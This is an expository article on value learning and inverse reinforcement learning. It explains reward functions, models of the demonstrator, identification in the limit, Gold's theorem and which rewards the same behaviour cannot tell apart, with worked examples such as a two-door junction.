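# Acting optimally without identifying the true reward: reliability criteria in value learning

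## Learning a reward from behaviour

Value learning is the study of machines that infer what people want from evidence and then act on what they infer. The evidence is usually behaviour, such as the routes drivers take or the treatments physicians choose, but it can also be a person's answers about which of two outcomes is better. Most of the theory represents what a person wants by a *reward function*, a rule that assigns each state, action or transition a number for how good it is. A value learner estimates this function and then looks for the actions that score highest on it. Economists have worked on the estimation problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice, and machine learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning.

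### Why learn a reward at all

In chess a programmer can write the reward down: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Few other goals are so easy to specify. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagined a superintelligent machine with the task of removing cancerous cells from a human body without harming the patient. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories across the biosphere or kidnapping test subjects. Soares argued that forbidding each bad plan as it comes to mind does not help much, because the machine would still search for the highest-scoring plan, which may be one that nobody thought of. As a remedy, Soares considered training the machine on examples, as engineers already do to recognise cats in video because nobody can write the rule for "cat" by hand. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, had earlier defined *value learners*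 as agents that learn and maximise a utility function they do not know at the start. Their designers must still supply an idea of what counts as evidence about that function, which is a large part of the difficulty.

The problem arises even without superintelligence. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward function is not trivial even for a robot that has to fit a peg into a hole using only camera images. Learning a reward can work at scale. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe to be the largest published application, a model with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model captures how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations built on it improved overall route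 quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Copying the person's actions would be simpler than learning a reward, but a copied policy can fail when the surroundings change. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives a common example, in which the demonstrations come from a simulator and the robot has to work in the real world. Economists want to know people's preferences for much the same reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has seldom varied the rate, so past data show little about what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust recount how a team of economists estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax and used them to compute what would happen under other rates. Maximising a reward can also let a machine do better than the person. A chess program that does this, instead of only imitating human games,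 can find strategies that no human has tried. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* bases its case for studying reward functions on this point.

### States, actions and regret

The usual formal setting is the *Markov decision process*, a model of an agent that makes one choice after another. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, and an *action* is one of the things it can do there. The *transition probability* p(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. It depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. States, actions and transition probabilities make up the *environment*. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, now.

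A *policy*, written π, is a rule for which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. Its *value* is the discounted sum of rewards that an agent following it can expect:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

Here E stands for the average over everything left to chance, both in the environment and in the policy. To compare single actions one needs a finer quantity, Q(s, a), which is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible ever after. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

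Q(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, b) ],

with the maximum running over the actions b available in the next state. Q appears on both sides, but the equation has exactly one solution. Start from any guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by γ at most.

An *optimal policy* takes only actions with the highest Q in every state. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can achieve the highest possible value and still choose badly in states it never visits, because value depends only on what the agent encounters.

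*Regret* measures how far a policy falls short. It is the best achievable value minus the value of the policy in question, with both computed under the true reward:

regret(π) = max V(π′) − V(π)

Lazzati and Metelli call the same quantity suboptimality, and they compute it in the environment where the learner has to act, which may differ from the one where the person was acting. A learner that does not know the true reward cannot compute its own regret, but a theorem can bound that regret whichever reward is true.

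### The inverse problem

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function that a given policy optimises in a given environment. They suggested that a machine could use this to acquire a skill from an expert, which they called apprenticeship learning, or that a scientist could use it to learn what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is maximising.

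Ng and Russell first characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then derived three algorithms. Two of them need the whole policy, meaning what the demonstrator would do in every state. One of these handles a finite table of states, and the other handles a state space that may be infinite, with a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The third algorithm needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is closer to what is available in practice. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, which is a problem for all three algorithms, so Ng and Russell used a heuristic that prefers a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This makes the search a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly, but the reward it finds may not be the demonstrator's own.

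### Three models of the demonstrator

Rewards never appear in the data, so to infer one from actions, the learner needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a demonstrator's reward produces the observed behaviour. This model specifies Dewey's "idea of what constitutes evidence". According to Skalse and Abate, most algorithms in the literature use one of three such models.

Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator is *optimal*, meaning that they always take an action with the highest Q. This assumption keeps the mathematics simple, but it is brittle. Suppose a person picks the better of two options ninety-nine times and the worse one once, by a slip. All hundred choices are optimal only if the reward rates the two options equally, so one mistake erases all the evidence from the other choices about which option is better.

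The *Boltzmann-rational* or noisily rational demonstrator can make mistakes, and makes costly ones less often than cheap ones. The probability of action a in state s is

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. The parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the choices approach optimal ones. If one action is worth 2 and its only alternative is worth 1, the person takes the better one about 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and more than 99 per cent of the time at β = 5. (Lazzati and Metelli divide by β where Skalse and Abate multiply, so in their notation a large β means a noisy person.)

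There is something slightly odd in this picture. The person is noisy now, yet Q rates each action as if all later choices were going to be perfect. The *maximum causal entropy* model removes the mismatch. It builds on a principle that Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, introduced. The demonstrator now maximises the discounted sum of reward plus a bonus, α times the entropy of the policy in each state visited. Entropy measures how spread out the choice probabilities are: it is zero when one action is certain and log 2, about 0.69, when two are equally likely. The best policy for this objective has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann formula, with 1/α in place of β and with a "soft" version of Q in place of the ordinary one:

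Q′(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ α log Σ exp(Q′(s′, b) / α) ]

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum, so a state is worth more when it leaves several good options open. Suppose one road ends at a café worth 1, while another leads to a square with two cafés, each also worth 1, and ignore discounting. Ordinary Q is 1 for both roads, so a Boltzmann-rational walker takes each half the time. For a maximum causal entropy walker with α = 1, the square is worth log(e + e), about 1.69, so the walker takes the road to it two times in three. Skalse and Abate give a more realistic example, in which a traveller can take a direct train or a route that is slightly faster if every connection works out. An optimal traveller might choose the connections, but a traveller who knows they are prone to mistakes has reason to take the direct train, and the entropy term roughly captures this.

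Gleave and Toyer explain that "causal" means the bonus covers only the randomness of the agent's own choices, given what it knows at the time. A bonus for the entropy of whole trajectories would also reward actions with unpredictable results, which would add a taste for risk to the model of the person.

Economists derived the same formula by assuming that the person always picks the best option, but that part of what makes an option attractive at the time is hidden from the observer. If these hidden parts follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the person's choices look random to the observer and have exactly the exponential probabilities above. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, when their scales match, the two accounts yield the same policy and the same distribution of observed trajectories. A record of states and actions therefore cannot show whether the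 person randomises or has hidden reasons.

None of the three models describes people accurately. Skalse and Abate say that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science, and they do not expect any model to be error-free.

### Two doors

A small example raises the main question. A person stands at a junction with two doors. The left door always leads to outcome A and the right door always leads to outcome B, and nothing happens after that. A third outcome, C, can't be reached through either door. The learner has watched the person pass through the junction many times, and the person always goes left.

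The table gives the true reward, R1, and two other reward functions that the learner might consider. R2 differs from R1 only in the reward it assigns to C. R0, the empty reward, is zero everywhere.

| Reward function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (true) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| R2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| R0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under R1, going left is worth 2 and going right is worth 1, so always going left is optimal and going right has a regret of 1. The same values hold under R2, since C never comes up. Under R0, every policy is optimal, including always going left. If a learner assumes the person acts optimally, all three rewards therefore fit the behaviour, and watching the person go left another thousand times would not change that.

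Modelling the person as noisy changes the result only for R0. If the person were Boltzmann-rational and had the reward R0, each choice would be a coin toss, and ten lefts in a row would have a probability of 1 in 1,024. Under R1 or R2 with β = 1, the probability is about 1 in 23. The maximum causal entropy model with α = 1 gives the same figures, because the person makes no further choice after the door. Under either model, the evidence soon favours R1 and R2 over R0, but it never distinguishes R1 from R2.

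R2 and R0 are both false, and both fit what an optimal person did, but they lead to different results when the learner chooses a door on the person's behalf. A learner that has settled on R2 is wrong about C but still goes left, so it loses nothing. A learner that has settled on R0 has no reason to prefer either door, and if it tosses a coin, its expected regret is one half.

How closely a learned reward must match the true one depends on what it is for. Skalse and Abate observe that when the aim is imitation, the inferred preferences need not be the demonstrator's real ones as long as they help, whereas someone who wants to understand the demonstrator needs them to be as accurate as possible. A value learner doesn't fit neatly into either case. It is meant to serve what the person really wants, but it does so by acting. A guarantee about its actions alone, known as pragmatic reliability,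 might therefore be all the person needs, even if the learner never identifies the true reward.

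## Identifying a hypothesis in the limit

The strictest demand on a value learner is that it settle on the true reward function. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied the general form of this demand since the 1960s in *formal learning theory*, where a learner might try to find out whether all ravens are black or which grammar underlies the speech a child hears. The field's central standard is *identification in the limit*, which requires the learner to reach the correct hypothesis after finitely many data points and never abandon it.

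### The definition

A *data stream* is an infinite sequence of observations. Each hypothesis allows some streams and excludes others. "All ravens are black", for instance, allows only the stream in which every observed raven is black. A learner is any function that takes the data seen so far and returns a conjecture. In the definition that Schulte (2005), in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, traces to Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold, a learner identifies a class of hypotheses if:

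for every hypothesis h in the class and every data stream that h allows, there is a time t such that the learner conjectures h at t and at every later time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) illustrates this with two ornithologists. The bold one conjectures that all ravens are black after seeing one black raven, and abandons the conjecture only if a raven of another colour appears. The sceptical one never goes beyond what the observations entail. The bold ornithologist ends up right on every stream of observations, whereas the sceptic never concludes that all ravens are black, even if they are.

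The quantifier over t comes after those over the hypothesis and the stream, so t can depend on both. If the first white raven is the ten-thousandth bird, the bold ornithologist is wrong until then but still meets the standard.

Identifying a hypothesis in the limit does not make the learner certain of it. If all ravens are black, the bold ornithologist is right from the first bird, but no number of black ravens rules out a white one. As William James put it, "no bell tolls" when science has found the answer. A hypothesis can even be identifiable when no finite amount of data could prove or refute it. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. Any finite sample fits both hypotheses, since the birds of the wrong colour may be the exceptions. Yet a learner that switches hypotheses whenever more than 70 per cent of the swans so far have the other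 colour will settle on the truth, because there are only finitely many exceptions.

Identification in the limit also has no deadline. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) shows this with two languages, where a language is a set of strings. One contains all strings and the other only those of even length. A learner can identify the true language by guessing the even one until an odd-length string appears, then switching for good. But no fixed number of strings is always enough. For example, an adversary can present a hundred distinct even-length strings and then declare the true language to be whichever one the learner did not guess. A deadline would be a single t that works for every hypothesis and every stream, so t would have to come before both in the definition.

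*Probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in the 1980s, does set a deadline, but its other requirements are weaker. It assumes that the data are random draws. After a number of draws fixed in advance, the learner must, with high probability, hold a hypothesis with a small error rate. According to Shafer's course notes, *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021), the limitations of the older definition help to explain the form of the PAC definition.

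A learner can get ever closer to the truth without settling on it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended the "straight rule", which estimates the chance of heads by the share of heads so far. With a fair coin the estimate tends to one half, but it can't equal one half after an odd number of tosses, so it never settles on the right value. Statistical hypotheses need a weaker standard, because no finite run of heads and tails logically rules out any bias between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one called *identification in chance*, under which the learner's probability of conjecturing the true hypothesis must approach 1 as the sample grows.

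### Gold's theorem

In 1967 Gold asked whether a learner could identify a language from positive examples alone, like a child who hears sentences but is never told which strings of words are ungrammatical. The examples may come in any order and with repeats, as long as every string of the language appears at least once. Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

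Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a one-paragraph proof. Let L∞ be the infinite language with strings w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, and let Lₙ be the finite language that contains just the first n of them. We show any learner w₁ repeatedly until it conjectures L₁, then add w₂ and repeat both strings until it conjectures L₂, and so on. If the learner never conjectures some Lₙ, it has failed to identify that language, because the first n strings repeated forever are a legitimate stream for it. Otherwise, the learner sees every string of L∞ and no others, so L∞ is the true language, but its conjecture keeps changing from L₁ to L₂ to L₃ without end.

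The theorem holds for every function from data to guesses, as Johnson points out, so it makes no assumption about how the learner works. Johnson lists cognitive scientists who mistakenly took it to concern only learners without biases, or with unlimited memory. Others blamed the complexity of human grammar, but a class containing only one language is trivially learnable, however complex that language is, because the learner can always guess it. An infinite class in which no two languages share a string is also easy to learn, because the first example identifies the language. The difficulty in Gold's class comes from how its languages overlap. L∞ contains every Lₙ, so a learner that guesses L∞ too early never sees a string that contradicts it.

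Counterexamples would remove the difficulty. Gold also considered an *informant*, which, in the words of an abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, "tells whether a string is in the language". The learner can put the finite languages and L∞ in a single list and always guess the first one that fits the data. Any wrong language disagrees with the true one about some string, and the informant eventually labels that string. The learner therefore rejects every wrong language listed before the true one, then guesses the true one and never changes its guess again.

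### Reliability and the short run

Putnam, a student of Reichenbach, developed the same standard independently of Gold and used it to criticise Rudolf Carnap's formulas for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam asked whether the degree of confirmation of a true generalisation would eventually rise above one half and stay there, and argued that Carnap's methods were worse at detecting general patterns than other methods. The philosopher Kevin Kelly later used the term *logical reliability* for guaranteed convergence to the right answer, whatever that answer is. In *Means-Ends Epistemology*, Schulte (2001) makes this the starting point of a general programme, in which one states a goal and a problem and asks which methods achieve the goal, instead of looking for universal rules of rational inference.

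Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds is a good test. All emeralds are *grue(t)* if those examined before time t are green and the rest are blue. Ten green emeralds fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue(11)" equally well. If the truth is either "all green" or "all grue(t)" for some t, a learner that conjectures "all green" until a blue emerald turns up identifies the truth in every case. A learner that always expects the next emerald to be blue never settles on "all green", even when it is true.

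Another student of Reichenbach's, Wesley Salmon, objected that such guarantees do not constrain conjectures in the short run. A rule could put the chance of heads at 1 for the first thousand tosses, whatever happens, and only then adopt the straight rule. In the limit it would do exactly as well as the straight rule. Schulte's 2005 paper generalizes this point. Given any reliable learner, any finite evidence and any hypothesis, however implausible, we can change the learner so that it conjectures that hypothesis on exactly that evidence and behaves as before on all other evidence. The new learner is still reliable, so reliability never rules out a particular conjecture on particular evidence. This is a bigger problem for value learning than for ornithology, because a value learner has to act on its current conjecture.

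Learning theorists reply by adding goals. One is to change one's mind as rarely as possible. A learner that starts with "all green" changes its mind at most once. If a learner instead conjectures grue(3) after seeing one green emerald and the emeralds stay green, it must eventually switch to "all green" or fail on that stream, and a blue emerald can then force a second change. Schulte proves that a reliable learner that never needs more than one change must either conjecture "all green" or withhold judgement while all the emeralds are green. A second goal, speed, determines when it should conjecture "all green". One learner dominates another if it never converges later and sometimes converges sooner, and a learner that withholds judgement can always be dominated. Only the learner that conjectures "all green" from the start meets both goals.

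These replies answer Salmon's charge that anything goes in the short run, but they leave open how long convergence will take. Schulte notes that a method can minimise worst-case convergence time only when the data will eventually entail the answer, in which case there was no real problem of induction. The advice also depends on which hypotheses are under consideration, and for some other sets of colour predicates the same reasoning favours grue. For an agent, a further problem is that counting mind changes treats a switch after three bad decisions the same as a switch after a million. Asymptotic optimality, a standard for agents' long-run behaviour, has the same problem, which is worse where early mistakes are permanent.

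### Two rewards with the same data

For a value learner, the hypotheses are reward functions, and the data stream is a record of what the demonstrator did in each state. Identification can fail here in a more basic way than in Gold's theorem, because two different rewards can both fit the entire infinite stream. In Gold's setting, each complete stream lists its whole language, so two different languages never share one, and the learner fails only because it has to guess after seeing a finite part of the stream.

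If two different rewards R and R′ allow the same stream, no learner identifies every reward in a class that contains both. A learner's conjectures depend only on the data, so on the shared stream it produces the same sequence of conjectures whichever reward is true. That sequence cannot settle on both R and R′, so there is at least one of them it does not settle on, and the learner fails when that reward is true.

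At the junction with two doors, R1, R2 and R0 all allow the stream in which an optimal person goes left forever, so exact identification is impossible there. A faster computer or a better algorithm would not help, because the proof assumes only that the learner works from the data.

A noisy demonstrator requires a slightly different argument, because such a person could produce any sequence of lefts and rights under any of the three rewards. The appropriate standard is identification in chance. R1 and R2, which differ only in the value of C, give every sequence the same probability. Whatever the learner's method, even if it randomizes, its probability p of conjecturing R1 after n observations is therefore the same under both rewards, and its probability of conjecturing R2 is at most 1 − p. The two probabilities can't both approach 1, as identification in chance requires. If the learner knows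 how noisy the person is, it can still distinguish R0 from the other two with probability approaching 1.

The philosopher Clark Glymour made an argument of the same form about the human mind. Psychologists infer which mental modules exist and how they connect from the abilities that people keep or lose after brain damage. Glymour argued that some arrangements of modules would produce exactly the same evidence of this kind, so no method is sure to find the true one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Glymour then explored richer evidence, and Jeffrey Bub showed that certain restrictive assumptions about how modules connect make the problem solvable. Both approaches have counterparts at the junction. The learner could watch the person choose in a building where some door leads to C, or its designer could assume a value for C. The assumption would make identification possible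 in principle, but if it is false, the learner will settle on a false reward.

One can also change what counts as a correct answer. Schulte's framework takes the definition of correctness as an input that reflects the inquirer's goals, and a correct answer need not be the true one. One option is to accept any reward that would produce the same evidence as the true reward, which makes it important to know exactly which rewards those are. Another is to ask the learner only which door to choose. Left is optimal under R1, R2 and R0, so a learner that has seen the person go left once can answer correctly from then on, although it will never identify which of the three rewards is true.

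### Generating without identifying

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the question in a similar way for languages. Their learner outputs a string at each step and does not have to name the language. It *generates in the limit* if, from some time on, every string it outputs belongs to the true language and has not yet appeared in the data. It gets no feedback on whether its strings are valid. All the candidate languages are infinite, so it never runs out of new strings. They proved that for every countable list of such languages, including many lists for which identification is impossible, some learner generates in the limit. The learner only needs to be able to check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list.

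One of their examples uses whole numbers as strings and arithmetic progressions as languages. Some progressions start at one number and go up forever, and others run forever in both directions. Identification fails here much as in Gold's theorem. The adversary lists the numbers from some starting point upwards until the learner guesses that starting point, then reveals a lower number and carries on. The true language is the set of all whole numbers, which the learner never settles on. Generation is easy, because once 5 and 8 have appeared, the learner knows that 11, 14, 17 and so on must belong to the language, whichever progression it is.

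The learner in this example outputs strings that belong to every candidate still consistent with the data, a set that Kleinberg and Mullainathan call the *closure*. For a finite list of languages, this method is enough, and it works once the learner has seen a fixed number of strings. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, stress that this number depends neither on which language is true nor on the order of the data. When the choice is between all strings and even strings, a learner that outputs new even strings is correct from the start, although no fixed number of strings is guaranteed to be enough to identify the language.

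With an infinite list the closure may contain nothing new. Suppose that each language is a progression with an arbitrary finite set of other numbers mixed in. Any finite sample might then consist entirely of these extra numbers, so no further number is certain to belong. The general method takes a different route:

1. Go through the list in order and discard every language that the data contradict.
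2. Among the rest, keep each language that lies inside all the remaining languages before it. The languages kept are *critical*, and each lies inside the one before.
3. At step t, output a new string from the last critical language among the first t on the list.

This works because the true language has a fixed place on the list. Any earlier language that does not contain it lacks one of its strings, and is eliminated when that string eventually appears in the data. Once all such languages are gone, the true language is critical, and every critical language after it is a subset of it. The learner may never find out which of them is the true one, but any string from a subset of the true language is valid.

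This caution makes the output narrow, because the learner may draw its strings from smaller and smaller parts of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether some loss of breadth is unavoidable, and *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) showed that it is for a large family of language models. The timing guarantee is also weaker for infinite lists. According to *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024), a learner that can only check whether strings belong to candidate languages cannot in general meet a deadline that depends on the true language but not on the order of the data.

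Kleinberg and Mullainathan do not discuss rewards, but much of their argument carries over if we replace languages with reward functions and valid strings with optimal actions. The closure then corresponds to the actions that are optimal under every reward still consistent with the data, such as going left at the junction. It also makes sense to prefer the reward with fewer optimal actions, as one would prefer the smaller language. Only the left door is optimal under R1, while both doors are optimal under R0, so a learner that cannot decide between the two rewards can safely act on R1. Narrowness matters less for actions than for strings because an agent needs only one optimal action in each state, whereas someone who can produce only one type of English sentence speaks poor English.

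The analogy breaks down because the proof assumes that the data eventually include every string of the true language, which lets the learner rule out the languages that would mislead it. In value learning, behaviour in one environment need not reveal everything that matters in another. Suppose the learner must choose in a building with a third door, leading to C, which the person at the junction never had. Under R1 the left door is still best, and taking the new door has a regret of 2. Under R2 the new door is best, and going left has a regret of 1. No action is optimal under both rewards, and the old data will never eliminate either of them, so the learner can no longer be sure of acting optimally without knowing which reward is true. An agent's actions can also change the evidence it receives, whereas a generator's output does not affect the strings it receives next.

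### Learning from policy trajectories

Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, study a setting closer to that of a learner that watches someone act. Their demonstrator is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Gold had shown that no algorithm learns all computable functions in the limit from inputs and outputs alone. Papazov and Flammarion let the learner also see a *policy trajectory*, which records every symbol the machine reads or writes and every move it makes along the tape, but not the machine's internal state. They compare the learner to a student who sees what a teacher writes on a blackboard but not what goes on in the teacher's brain.

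With this evidence, one algorithm can learn every function that a Turing machine can compute. A trajectory helps because it shows how many steps the computation took. Given only an input and an output, a learner testing a candidate machine may not be able to tell whether the candidate is slow or will run forever. With a trajectory, it can run the candidate for the same number of steps and reject it if any move differs. Even a rough upper bound on the running time is enough for learning in the limit.

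The guarantee has the same form as Gold's, with a convergence time that depends on the machine, the inputs and their order. Convergence can take very long because the algorithm works through candidate machines from the smallest up, and the computation required grows faster than exponentially with the number of internal states. A helpful teacher can't always shorten this time. Papazov and Flammarion prove that no learning algorithm allows a teacher to compute, for every machine, a set of examples that is sure to lead the learner to the right function, even when the machines are limited to those whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the input.

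The learner succeeds if it reproduces the demonstrator's function, and it never infers a reward. It also does not have to find the demonstrator's inner workings, since any machine that gives the same outputs on the inputs that occur counts as correct. Papazov and Flammarion allow those inputs to come from a restricted source, such as a robot seeing only the cases relevant to one task. Two machines that agree on all of these cases may differ on others, so the guarantee does not extend to inputs from outside the source.

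## Which reward functions the same behaviour cannot tell apart

A learner that can't identify the true reward function may still converge on one that works just as well. The second standard for value learning requires the learner's reward to be *equivalent* to the true one in the limit. An equivalence relation sorts all reward functions into classes, with each function in exactly one class, and the choice of relation determines how strict the standard is. Any guess would meet the standard if all rewards were equivalent, while exact identification would again be necessary if each reward were equivalent only to itself.

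Skalse and Abate compare two such relations. Two rewards are indistinguishable if they lead the demonstrator to the same policy, and interchangeable if the learner gets the same result from either. The demonstrator's policy is good enough evidence for the learner's purpose exactly when indistinguishable rewards are always interchangeable. Otherwise, the policy's ambiguity carries over to anything the learner computes from it. At the junction with two doors, R1 and R2 are indistinguishable and interchangeable. If the person is optimal, R1 and the empty reward R0 are indistinguishable but not interchangeable.

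### Scaling, shifting, shaping and redistributing

Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant multiplies every policy's value by the same constant. If we triple R1, the left door is worth 6 and the right door 3, so left is still best. The regret of going right rises from 1 to 3, but only because the unit has changed. Tripling R1 would, however, change the behaviour of a noisy person. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, their chance of going left rises from 73 to 95 per cent. A learner that doesn't know β couldn't tell whether the rewards or β had tripled, because only the product of β and Q appears in the formula.

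Adding a constant c to the reward of every transition raises the value of every policy by c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ). With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, every policy gains 10. The ranking of policies stays the same because every policy receives the constant for equally long. If rewards stopped when a task was finished, an extra 1 per step would favour policies that took longer to finish.

*Potential shaping* is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward to

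R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a traveller can reach a destination in two steps, through either X or Y. Let the potential be 2 at the start, 5 at X, −3 at Y and 10 at the destination. Shaping then adds these amounts:

| Route | First step | Second step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through X | 0.9 · 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 0.9 · 10 − 5 = 4 | 2.5 + 0.9 · 4 = 6.1 |
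| Through Y | 0.9 · (−3) − 2 = −4.7 | 0.9 · 10 + 3 = 12 | −4.7 + 0.9 · 12 = 6.1 |

The single steps look very different, but the totals agree, because the potential of the middle state cancels:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

On a longer path every intermediate potential cancels in the same way, and discounting shrinks the last one towards zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it does not depend on the policy. Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced potential shaping in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies for any transition probabilities. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state adds 0.9 · (−10) + 10 = 1 to the reward for each transition.

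Shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action a, so it preserves the differences in value between actions in the same state but changes the differences between states. A learner that has identified the reward only up to shaping therefore cannot determine how much better off the person would be starting in one state than in another, even if it can predict everything the person would do in both.

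The last change moves reward between the possible results of an action. Suppose someone rebuilds the junction so that the left door leads to A or B with even chance and the right door leads to C. Let R3 be a rival to R1 that swaps the rewards of A and B:

| Reward function | A | B | C | Left door, on average | Right door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (true) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| R3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

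A person with either reward behaves in the same way, because someone choosing a door can only weigh the average. Skalse and Abate call this *S′-redistribution*, after the symbol for the next state. Two rewards differ by it if, for every state s and action a,

E[R(s, a, s′)] = E[R′(s, a, s′)],

where E averages over the next states that the action can lead to. The averages have to agree for every action. If the right door still led to B, it would be worth 1 under R1 and 2 under R3, and the person would go left under R1 and right under R3. Redistribution also permits any change at all to the reward of a transition that never happens. This is how R1 and R2 differ at the original junction, where no door leads to C.

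### Same best policies or same ranking

Two reward functions can have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. For example, if the building has a third door that leads to C, R1 ranks the doors A, B, C from best to worst. A reward of 2 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C has the same optimal policy but ranks C above B. A learner that always finds the best door would do equally well with either reward, but if it had to choose between a plan leading to B and one leading to C, it would need the right ranking.

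Skalse and Abate give exact conditions for both relations. Two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution can turn one into the other. The ranking is by expected value from a given distribution of starting states, but two rewards that give the same ranking for one distribution do so for all.

For rewards that share only their optimal policies, the condition is looser. R′ has the same optimal policies as R if and only if there is some function ψ of the state such that, for every state and action,

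E[R′(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R. The function ψ plays the part of a new value function. We can choose it freely and then set the new rewards to match, provided that the optimal actions reach ψ(s) and all others fall short. At the two-door junction we could make the left door worth 100 and the right door −50, with ψ equal to 100 at the junction. We could not turn R1 into R0, since both doors would then reach ψ. Skalse and Abate call such a change an *optimality-preserving transformation*.

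If two reward functions rank all policies the same way, they have the same optimal policies. The converse fails in every environment except those with a single state and two actions, where knowing the better action is enough to determine the ranking.

### What each behavioural model leaves open

These relations let us state precisely what a learner can find out under each model of the demonstrator. The table gives Skalse and Abate's results for a learner that sees the whole policy and knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and how noisy the demonstrator is.

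| Demonstrator | Changes to the reward that the policy cannot reveal | Are the optimal policies known? | Is the ranking known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, but may never take some of the optimal actions | More than optimality-preserving transformations | No | No |
| Optimal, and sometimes takes each optimal action | Optimality-preserving transformations | Yes | Only in special cases |
| Boltzmann-rational | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |
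| Maximum causal entropy | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows show why R0, under which both doors are optimal, is hard to rule out. If the learner could assume that the person sometimes takes every optimal action, a long run of left choices would count against R0, and the learner could recover the set of optimal policies. Without that assumption, it cannot tell whether an action the person never takes is worse or just as good.

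It may seem odd that a person who makes mistakes is more informative than one who doesn't. The reason is that the frequency of a mistake depends on its cost. For a Boltzmann-rational person,

log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].

If the person goes left 73 per cent of the time and β = 1, the log-odds of going left are log(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1, which matches the gap between the doors under R1. An optimal person who goes left reveals only that the gap is not negative. A learner that doesn't know β loses only the scale of the reward, which does not affect the ranking.

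The learner cannot recover the reward itself under either noisy model. Skalse develops the same analysis in a 2025 thesis, crediting part of it to joint work with Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, and argues that we should expect such ambiguity because people can have different reasons for doing the same thing. The ambiguity is harmless if the learner will act in the environment where it watched the person.

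### One free number for each state

The best-known theorem of this kind concerns a demonstrator who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. It applies to rewards that depend on the state and the action, with the next state already averaged out, so redistribution drops out of the statement. Two rewards R and R′ lead to the same policy if and only if, for some function Φ,

R(s, a) − R′(s, a) = Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)].

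This is potential shaping with the sign of Φ reversed, which makes no difference because Φ can be any function. Kang credits the result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, who stated it for entropy-regularised behaviour in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021).

The proof is short. Let V(s) be the soft value of a state, meaning α log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / α), where Q is the soft version. The formula for the person's choice probabilities then becomes α log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Since Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], we can solve for the reward:

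R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

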